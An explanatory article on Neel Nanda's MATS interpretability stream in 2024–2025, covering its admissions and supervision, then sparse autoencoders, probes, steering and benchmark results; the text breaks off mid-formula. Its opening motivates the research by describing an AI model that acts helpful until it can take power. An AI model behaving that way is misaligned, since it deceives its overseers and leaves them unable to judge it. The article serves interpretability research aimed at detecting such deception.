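# Neel Nanda's MATS interpretability stream with Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Arthur Conmy, 2024–2025

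## How the stream works, who supervises it, and what a sparse autoencoder is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. Training produces a model that performs well but doesn't show which algorithm the model uses, so researchers try to work it out from the model's weights and the numbers it computes along the way. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a safety motive for this work on the MATS mentor page *AI Interpretability*. A model that really is helpful and one that acts helpful until it can take power may behave alike, so it would be valuable to tell them apart by looking inside.

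The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) is an independent research program that pairs newcomers to AI safety, called scholars and lately also fellows, with established mentors. MATS started in late 2021 and runs two cohorts a year, mostly in Berkeley, California. By late 2024 it had supported 344 scholars and 69 mentors. Each mentor, or small team of mentors, runs a "stream" with its own subject and admission standards.

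Nanda's stream is large, and took 10 of the program's 63 scholars in Winter 2023–24. In 2024 and 2025, two of his DeepMind colleagues, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Arthur Conmy, co-supervised many of its projects. Early projects were mostly about sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal state into parts that people can read. Later projects were about models that reason in writing and how fine-tuning changes models. Four cohorts did their main research in those two years: Winter 2023–24 (5.0), Summer 2024 (6.0), Winter 2024–25 (7.0) and Summer 2025 (8.0). A fifth, Winter 2026 (9.0), continued work on several of the same subjects.

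### A research task as the application

Nanda asks applicants to do some research, while most MATS streams of this period had them fill in a general form and then answer a mentor's questions. For the Winter 2026 cohort, which took applications in late summer 2025, applicants had to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send in a write-up with an executive summary. They could use language models as much as they liked. There is no interview. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* quotes Nanda describing the Summer 2024 admissions as resting heavily on a work task. According to his entry on the MATS mentor page, he much prefers a small claim with rigorous evidence to a fascinating one that the applicant oversells, and he looks for people who run experiments early instead of reading papers for months.

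About 32 applicants then enter a paid five-week online phase. The first three weeks are part-time and loosely organised, with talks, reading and research projects that last a few days. The last two weeks are a full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda picks about eight people, largely based on their sprints, for a 12-week research phase in Berkeley, where each pair writes a paper. He meets each pair for an hour and a half a week and answers some questions on Slack in between. With four pairs, he spends six hours a week in meetings, so the scholars carry out nearly all of the research themselves. Nanda aims to provide judgement about which problem to pick, when to abandon it, and what else could explain a result. Afterwards, scholars can apply for an extension of three to twelve months, which many use to finish the paper and some to write a second.

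Ha (2025) told prospective applicants in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* that the stream opens before the others to make room for its training phase, which is why its deadline is early. According to *Stream–applicant matching*, an analysis of the Summer 2026 cohort, MATS reorganised that cohort's admissions around its first centralised review of applications, but Nanda kept a separate process.

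The stream was a little different in 2024. Applicants for Winter 2023–24 had about 10 hours for the task, with a limit of 16. MATS announced a remote phase with two weeks of learning and a two-week sprint, with a $4,800 stipend. The research phase lasted ten weeks and the usual extension four months, and MATS still offered those lengths for Winter 2024–25. The share of people who go on from the training phase to the research phase has fallen, from 9 of 19 in the round before Winter 2023–24 to 10 of 30 that winter and about 8 of 32 under the 2025 plan.

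Nanda is frank about the drawbacks. The application takes a lot of time, and he advises people who don't expect to enjoy it to skip it. Some participants find the competition of the online phase very stressful, even though they are generally nice to each other. He is one person working with more than thirty participants, so those who need structure tend to do poorly. Most events fall between 5 and 8 pm UK time, which is a bad time for people in Asia, and people with full-time jobs have little time for the work. Past scholars have also told him that his feedback can be blunt.

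### Who supervised what

For Winter 2024–25, MATS named "Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy" together as the two mentors with an early deadline and an October training phase, but its mentor page gave them separate entries. In his entry, Conmy asked for original ways to scale up interpretability, or for evidence that access to a model's internals helps with practical problems such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. He expected to meet scholars once a week for over an hour, and more often when a paper was due. Most likely, the two mentors shared an intake but supervised scholars partly separately.

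Conmy had already written several interpretability papers when he became a MATS scholar under Nanda in 2023. He joined DeepMind the same year, and by August 2025 he led an applied interpretability team there, reporting to Nanda. He later ran his own stream. In May 2026 MATS's *Arthur Conmy* described weekly one-hour group meetings, extra meetings as needed, and a mentor who likes to be closely involved in projects. Conmy also interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda cannot take on.

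Conmy was at DeepMind throughout 2024 and 2025, but sources differ on his current employer. A newer version of the same page, MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, from June 2026 or later, lists Anthropic as his employer and DeepMind as a past one. His own website, last updated on June 2, 2026, still lists him at DeepMind. He most likely moved around the middle of 2026 and has not updated the site.

Rajamanoharan's role is harder to determine, because MATS did not list Rajamanoharan among its interpretability mentors for Winter 2024–25. The evidence comes from author lists. ML Anthology's bibliography *Rajamanoharan, Senthooran* includes 2025 papers written with Nanda and with scholars such as Joshua Engels, on whether sparse autoencoders are useful and on how models represent whether they have information about an entity. By the Winter 2026 cohort, scholars explicitly named Nanda and Rajamanoharan as their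 supervisors in several research posts. Author lists don't show how two or three senior researchers divided the supervision of a paper, so it is safer to describe most projects from 2024 and 2025 as joint work.

### Papers and jobs

By August 2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He counted 15 papers at top conferences. Almost every scholar in recent cohorts had published at least one conference paper as co-first author. Seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at frontier AI labs, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored in Winter 2023–24, heads the institute's work on model transparency, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

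These are good numbers, especially compared with MATS's survey of scholars from all streams who had stayed on for the 2024 extension. About 75% had published their research in some form, but three of the 18 who answered had no job five months later. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier laboratory and then did so. But the sample was small, and the scholars had had only a few months to find such a job.

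It is hard to tell how much of the stream's record is due to the stream. Nanda reports that his scholars do research well, but he selects them by watching them do research on two occasions, and many of them would presumably have published anyway. Conmy and Engels each had several interpretability papers before they arrived. However, five of the eight scholars in Summer 2025 had very little experience in the field, and some of them had influential results by the middle of the program. This counts against the idea that Nanda only picks people who are already experts, though he may still be good at spotting talent.

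People who narrowly missed the cut after the sprint are the natural comparison group, but a poor control, because Nanda helped many of them too. They also do rather well. In Summer 2025, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers from their sprint projects. The median participant rated the online phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as whatever they would have done otherwise, and 14 people sat in on the Winter 2023–24 edition knowing that they could not advance. This suggests that people benefit from the online phase, but it doesn't show how large the effect of supervision is. A conference paper is also only weak evidence of a contribution to safety, which has to be judged from the research itself.

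### Activations, probes, steering and ablation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation, which is a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries. Single entries are often hard to interpret. Researchers have had more success interpreting directions, which are particular mixtures of entries. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that several lines of evidence suggest activations are largely sums of a few meaningful vectors, out of a great many that the model could use.

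The simplest way to look for such a direction is a linear probe. For example, to test whether a model's activations encode that a request is harmful, a researcher collects activations from harmful and harmless requests, labels them, and fits a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ is high for the harmful requests and low for the rest. If the probe works on new requests, the information is present in the activations in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.

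To find out whether a direction matters, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. In steering, they add a direction to the activation while the model is running. They might average the activations from 32 cheerful prompts and subtract the average from 32 gloomy ones to get a direction $\mathbf{v}$. They then replace the activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and see whether the model writes more cheerfully. In ablation, they remove a direction. If $\mathbf{v}$ has length one, the new activation is $\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{v})\mathbf{v}$, which has no component along $\mathbf{v}$. If a behaviour disappears, the model needed that direction for it, unless the intervention broke the model more generally. Researchers therefore also check that unrelated abilities remain.

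Probes and steering vectors require few resources, which makes them natural baselines, the simpler methods that a new technique must beat to prove useful. They are limited because someone has to think of a property before they can label examples of it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, separate from the language model, trained to reproduce activations from the model using only a few entries for each from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and a strength $f_i$ that varies by token and is usually zero. Researchers use SAEs to try to identify the model's concepts without labeled data. SAE projects dominated the stream's earlier rounds, but Nanda had become less enthusiastic about them by early 2025.

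Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the network as two steps. The encoder computes the strengths, and the decoder turns them back into an activation:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x})=\sigma(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_i),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent has its own weight vector $\mathbf{w}_i$, constant $b_i$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. Training adjusts all of these, along with the constant vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. There are $M$ latents, far more than the $n$ entries of the activation, and $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ is the list of all their strengths. The function $\sigma$ switches weak latents off. Training minimises a loss with two main parts:

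$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the copy. The second is a sparsity penalty. In the simplest case, $S$ is the number of active latents and $\lambda$ is the amount each one adds to the loss. The two parts trade off because, with a dictionary of fixed size, using fewer latents generally makes the copy worse.

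A toy case makes this concrete. Say the activation is $\mathbf{x}=(3.0,\,2.3)$ and the dictionary has three latents, with directions $\mathbf{d}_1=(0.6,\,0.8)$, $\mathbf{d}_2=(1,\,0)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3=(0.8,\,-0.6)$. The encoder gives them raw strengths of 2.9, 1.1 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the first two stay as they are and the third drops to zero, so the strengths become 2.9, 1.1 and 0. Leaving out the constant $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder rebuilds the activation from two directions:

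$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=2.9\,\mathbf{d}_1+1.1\,\mathbf{d}_2=(2.84,\,2.32)$$

The squared error is 0.026. The penalty is 0.02 for each active latent, so two latents add 0.04, for a total loss of 0.066. Keeping the third latent would cut the error to 0.010 but raise the penalty to 0.06, for a total of 0.070, so the sparser description has a slightly lower loss. If the penalty were 0.01 per latent, keeping the third would give the lower loss.

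The threshold in this example works like the ones in *Jumping Ahead*, where each latent has its own threshold, set during training. Strengths above the threshold pass through unchanged, which is an advantage over an older kind of SAE that sets only negative values to zero. To set the third latent to zero, the older kind could subtract 0.5 from all three raw strengths, but that would also shrink the other two to 2.4 and 0.6 and make the copy much worse.

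To work out what a latent means, researchers usually collect the passages of text on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. If the passages are all about, say, legal contracts, they give the latent that label. The label is a guess that they still have to test, for example by steering with the latent's direction. Nanda (2025), in *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, prefers the word "latent" to the more common "feature" because people use "feature" both for the dictionary entry and for the concept in the model that the entry is supposed to capture, and the two match imperfectly.

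The loss doesn't guarantee that latents will match human concepts, because it measures only how good the copy is and how few latents it takes. Researchers hope that a short description of an activation will also be meaningful. They can test part of this by replacing the original activation with the copy and measuring how much worse the language model gets at predicting text. This shows whether the SAE has lost something the model needs, but not whether the latents are the right units. When Lieberum and colleagues released their SAEs in 2024, the field had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

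## 2024 to early 2025: building, using and repairing sparse autoencoders

In April 2024, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind mainly wanted to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic research on how SAEs work. The team was unsure how much this would help with safety, so it chose steering as a practical task to try SAEs on. In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda started from an earlier experiment that made GPT-2 XL write angrily by steering with the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm". They put the "Anger" activation through an SAE and found that the most active latent represented anger. Adding only that latent's direction worked better than adding the whole original vector, for the same damage to the model's general predictions.

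A second attempt, with weddings as the theme, had mixed results. A vector built only from the latents that obviously fit weddings was notably worse than the original.

### Gated SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs and Gemma Scope

The standard SAE of early 2024 had a flaw called shrinkage. Ordinary training cannot directly minimise the number of active latents, because that number changes in jumps, so researchers penalised the sum of the latents' strengths instead. This penalty pushes every strength down. If a single latent has to reproduce an activation of size 1, and the penalty is 1 per unit of strength, training minimises $(1-f)^2+f$, where $f$ is the latent's strength. The minimum is at $f=0.5$, so the reconstruction is half the correct size, even though $f=1$ would reproduce the activation exactly.

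Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed this by splitting the encoder's work in two. One part decides which latents are active and the other estimates how strong they are:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})=\mathbb{1}[\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x})>0]\odot\text{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x}))$$

Both $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ terms are linear functions of the activation. The first factor is a gate, equal to 1 or 0 for each latent. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't push the strengths down. Gated SAEs take up to 50% more computation per training step than standard SAEs, so the team gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. Gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active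 latents to reconstruct activations similarly well, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. In a small blind study, human raters found both kinds of latents about equally interpretable.

JumpReLU SAEs, the kind with thresholds from the toy example above, followed in July 2024. Rajamanoharan and colleagues dropped the two-part encoder and penalised the number of active latents directly. The difficulty was how to train the thresholds. On any one token, moving a threshold very slightly almost always changes nothing, so training gets no signal. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss changes smoothly:

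$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i}=\big(\mathbb{E}[I_i\mid\pi_i=\theta_i]-\lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the threshold of latent $i$, $\pi_i$ is its raw strength on a token, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often raw strengths fall right at the threshold. $I_i$ is how much worse the copy gets when the latent drops out there. If this is smaller than the penalty $\lambda$, dropping the latent in these borderline cases is a net gain, so training raises the threshold. The team estimated the quantities from tokens whose raw strengths fell within a narrow window around the threshold.

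On Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open language models, JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed activations more accurately than gated SAEs with the same number of active latents. They were also at least as good as TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ strongest latents on each token. JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents.

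Lieberum and colleagues then trained JumpReLU SAEs on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on some layers of the 27B model, and released them as Gemma Scope. The expense of training such a set had kept most researchers outside companies from doing this kind of work. With Gemma Scope, a pair of MATS scholars could start studying a model's latents right away. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

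### Finding out whether a model recognises a name

When language models don't know something, they sometimes say so and sometimes hallucinate, making up an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando, Oscar Obeso and colleagues used Gemma Scope to look for what determines which of the two a model does. Ferrando and Obeso did the work at MATS, with Rajamanoharan and Nanda as co-authors.

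They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, songs and cities from the database Wikidata and tested the model on facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. Some labels are wrong, since a model can guess a fact correctly, or know an entity but miss the few facts tested.

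Next, they recorded the activation at the last token of each name and counted how often each latent was active. A latent's separation score is the difference between two shares:

$$s^{\text{unknown}}=f^{\text{unknown}}-f^{\text{known}}$$

For example, a latent that is active on 80% of unknown basketball players and 5% of known ones scores 0.75 for players, but it might respond to something specific to basketball. Ferrando and colleagues therefore took each latent's lowest score across the four types of entity, and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest, so a latent that scores 0.6 on all four types ranks above one that scores 0.9 on three and 0.2 on the fourth. They picked a "known" latent in the same way, with the subtraction reversed, and excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

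In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" latent responds to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" latent to the made-up names Wilson Brown and *20 Angry Men*. On 283 songs that came out after the model's training data ended, the "unknown" latent was active 53% of the time and the "known" latent 6%. The difference is in the right direction, although the "unknown" latent missed almost half of the songs. Ferrando and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the latents' activity and how predictable the words are.

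The main experiment tested whether these latents affect the model's behavior. It used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions, although the SAEs came from the base version. On 100 questions about unknown entities, raising the "unknown" latent brought refusals close to 100% for all four types of entity. Raising the "known" latent reduced refusals slightly. For instance, the model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the "known" latent was raised.

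These interventions were strong, at about twice the size of the activation. Such a large push might change a model's answers whatever its direction, so Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten random latents as a control, at the same layer and strength. The effect of steering depended heavily on strength. When asked about Leo Barnhorst, a player classed as unknown to the model, the unsteered model gave Berlin as his birthplace. At strengths from 200 to 400 it declined to answer, and from 700 upwards its text started to break down. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. This is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction, because removal adds nothing artificial.

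The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and raising the "known" latent in Llama did not reduce refusals. The evidence on the mechanism is also mixed. A model recalls a fact by using attention heads, which move information between tokens, to fetch it from the entity's name. Raising the "unknown" latent made these heads pay less attention to the name. In Gemma 2 2B, this drop was significantly larger than the drop from nine of the ten random latents. In the 9B model, it was significantly larger than the drop from only one of the ten, though the second-best "unknown" latent did much better.

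Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that predict mistakes when a chat model does answer. The best one in Gemma 2B, an older model, activates on text about undisclosed or unknown things, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation. Given one wrong and one right answer, this latent would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak to rely on for detecting hallucinations. The experiment also didn't compare the latent with a linear probe, so it doesn't show that an SAE was necessary.

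### Sharing latents across a batch

Other scholars tried to improve SAEs. A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents, $k$, on every token, whether the token is a comma or a rare name. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) let this number vary between tokens by keeping the $n\times k$ strongest latent activations across a training batch of $n$ tokens.

Say $k$ is 2 and there are three tokens. The strongest latents have strengths 5, 4 and 3 on the first token, 6 and 1 on the second, and 4.5, 3.5 and 0.5 on the third. Keeping the six largest values (6, 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3) gives the tokens three, one and two latents respectively. TopK would drop the 3 on the first token and keep the 1 on the second.

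After training, a token's latents shouldn't depend on which other tokens are in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with one fixed threshold. They take the smallest strength that survived in each of a number of training batches and average these values. The trained SAEs had a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU in every setting, but it did less damage to the language model's predictions only in the sparsest setting, with 16 active latents. BatchTopK is easier to tune than JumpReLU because researchers can set the average number of active latents directly, instead of training several SAEs to find a suitable penalty. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret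 the latents, and assumed they would be about as interpretable as TopK's.

### Are latents the basic parts of a model's thinking?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue against many researchers' hope that a large enough SAE would find the true list of a model's concepts. They call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique and complete, and its members can't be broken down further.

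They tested completeness by "stitching", which means moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the combined SAE is probably representing the same thing twice, and the latent should replace similar latents in the smaller SAE instead. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they first sorted latents by how closely their directions matched any direction in the smaller SAE.

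In a comparison of two SAEs for GPT-2 Small, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents had no close match among the smaller one's 768. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some concepts. But many other latents in the larger SAE were finer versions or combinations of latents that the smaller one already had.

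SAEs learn latents for combinations of features because this reduces the number of latents active at once. A small SAE might describe three colours and three shapes with six latents, using two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE with nine latents can have one for each coloured shape and use only one at a time. This lowers the sparsity penalty but leaves the SAE without a latent for "blue".

To take such latents apart, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the directions in another SAE's dictionary. It described each of 49,152 latents using about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the right latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time,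 compared with 20% by chance.

This is good evidence that many latents are not the smallest parts, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so its descriptions leave out a lot. Even if researchers can split a latent into parts, the language model may still use it as one unit. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task.

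### Keeping general concepts in large dictionaries

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, and larger ones have other problems. In feature splitting, a general latent is replaced by more specific ones. A punctuation latent, for example, might split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation as a whole. Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general latent remains but fails to activate on some words it should cover. A latent for female words might activate on "she", "girl" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because a separate latent for "Lily" activates instead.

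The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. If an SAE has one latent for female words and another for "Lily", both must fire on the word "Lily". If the Lily latent's direction also includes the female part, only that latent has to fire. The general latent then stays off on "Lily", so anyone relying on it, for instance to check whether a model treats a name as female, would get the wrong answer for that name.

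Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tackled both problems by training dictionaries of several sizes inside one another, like Russian dolls. The first $m$ latents have to make a good copy $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ on their own, for each size $m$ in a list $\mathcal{M}$, and the loss adds up the errors:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m=\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

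The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, keeps latents from going permanently inactive. For Gemma 2 2B, the dictionary sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Suppose a latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and a latent for "Lily" comes later. If the general latent did not activate on "Lily", the smallest dictionary would have no latent to replace it and would reconstruct the activations less accurately, which would increase the loss. Early latents therefore tend to represent general concepts, and later latents specific ones.

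In an artificial dataset where the true concepts were known, an ordinary SAE showed absorption and a Matryoshka SAE recovered the concepts almost perfectly. To test for absorption in Gemma, Bussmann and colleagues used the first letters of words, since a latent for "starts with E" should be active on every word that starts with E. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs needed only one latent per letter, while BatchTopK SAEs needed three.

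In exchange, the copy is slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variation in the activations instead of 72%, and training takes about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues take the result as a sign that other problems with SAEs may also have simple solutions. That hope is reasonable for absorption and splitting, which come from the training objective. But the result doesn't show that the remaining latents are canonical, and the researcher still has to choose the list of sizes.

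### Does a better copy mean a better SAE?

Most of the work on new kinds of SAEs had judged them by how good a copy they make with a given number of active latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built a broader benchmark at MATS, with Nanda as a supervisor and Conmy as a co-author. It has eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's copy |
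| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict when it is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can identify a labelled concept, such as a profession |
| Feature absorption | Whether first-letter latents have gaps |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact |
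| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan and leave its language as French |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating latents for gender corrects a biased classifier of professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating one concept's latents harms only the probe for that concept |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. SAEs that reconstructed the model's activations more accurately did not reliably score better on other measures. With few active latents, BatchTopK was the most accurate and Matryoshka ranked well below it. Yet Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of 40 to 200 active latents. The oldest design, which was the least accurate, had the highest score of all for probing with a single latent, but only with more than 200 latents active.

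Increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstructions and automated interpretability scores, but most designs got worse on absorption and spurious correlation removal. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved at removing spurious correlations and got only slightly worse on absorption, which fits the idea that splitting and absorption hold large SAEs back. However, their advantage on spurious correlation removal did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this small model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

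Some of these measures have since turned out to be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the benchmark he had helped to write. When he ablated 500 latents, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. When he ablated only 10, the spurious correlation removal score still fell for two of four SAEs. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using either measure to evaluate SAEs. The other measures were noisier than people had assumed. A newer version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable, but even it was poor at distinguishing close variants of the same design.

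The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because Chanin rejects two of the five measures on which they did best. It doesn't affect the absorption result, which Chanin did not audit and which the artificial dataset supports. The main finding of SAEBench also still holds, since absorption alone shows that an SAE can copy its input slightly better and have much less reliable latents.

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, which can't show whether they are worth using. Karvonen and colleagues noted that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, but kept those tasks to cover a wide range of uses.

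## Early 2025: sparse autoencoders against simpler methods, and DeepMind's change of agenda

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAEs against ordinary methods on the practical task of training probes. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels led the project at MATS, with Rajamanoharan, Nanda and Max Tegmark of MIT as co-authors.

They chose probing because people already use it and because SAEs could plausibly improve it. An ordinary probe can put weight on any of an activation's thousands of entries, so it may pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. If SAE latents match real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should pick up fewer of these patterns, especially when data are scarce or messy.

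### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, took the activation at the last token, and passed it through a Gemma Scope SAE. They then kept the latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" examples $T_1$ and the "no" examples $T_0$:

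$$\left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1} f_i(\mathbf{x}_j)-\frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0} f_i(\mathbf{x}_j)\right|$$

The SAE probe was a logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, on the top 16 or 128 latents. The baselines were five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

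For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUC on held-out validation data, then measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the five baselines and once with SAE probes added. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach, because it treats SAE probes as an extra arrow alongside the methods a researcher already has.

With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen because validation scores are noisy, so a probe may score best on the validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data than the method it replaced.

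Picking the best SAE by its test score would have made SAE probes look much better. Suppose a baseline and 20 SAE probes all have a true AUC of 0.90, and chance shifts each measured score by about 0.01. The best of the 20 will typically score about 0.92, even though none is better than the baseline. A researcher with a new problem can't choose this way, because the test data represent cases they haven't seen yet.

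### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and unfamiliar data

SAEs should have had the best chance of helping in harder conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting, though researchers would still have picked them fairly often, on up to 40 datasets. Flipping labels also corrupted the validation data, so in that test the team compared only one SAE probe with logistic regression.

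For the fourth condition, they trained probes normally and tested them on eight datasets with altered inputs, such as translated sentences or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad. Removing latents that looked irrelevant to the task improved the probes on two of three datasets, but by much less than their performance had dropped.

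Kantamneni and colleagues replicated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs that another group had trained. They also compared eight kinds of SAE from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma 2 2B. Although reconstructions had improved over more than a year, newer kinds did only slightly better as probes, and the trend was not statistically significant.

### Apparent advantages that baselines matched

People can read descriptions of latents, so SAEs might still help them understand their data. This seemed to work on CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent activated on many ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a strong latent responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely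 to end in a full stop, so a probe could do well without learning anything about writing style.

Logistic regression also revealed both problems. It flagged mislabelled CoLA sentences, and the other dataset's probe responded most to punctuation when the team ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text. SAEs did keep one advantage, which was accuracy on the mislabelled CoLA sentences. The single latent was more accurate there than a 128-latent SAE probe, and logistic regression did considerably worse than both. The SAE had learned its latents without those labels, which probably protected them from the labellers' mistakes.

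Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the comparison was unfair, because the ordinary probes still saw only the last token. They therefore trained a baseline that learns which tokens to look at:

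$$\text{score}=\sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q}}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{x}_s\cdot\mathbf{q}}}$$

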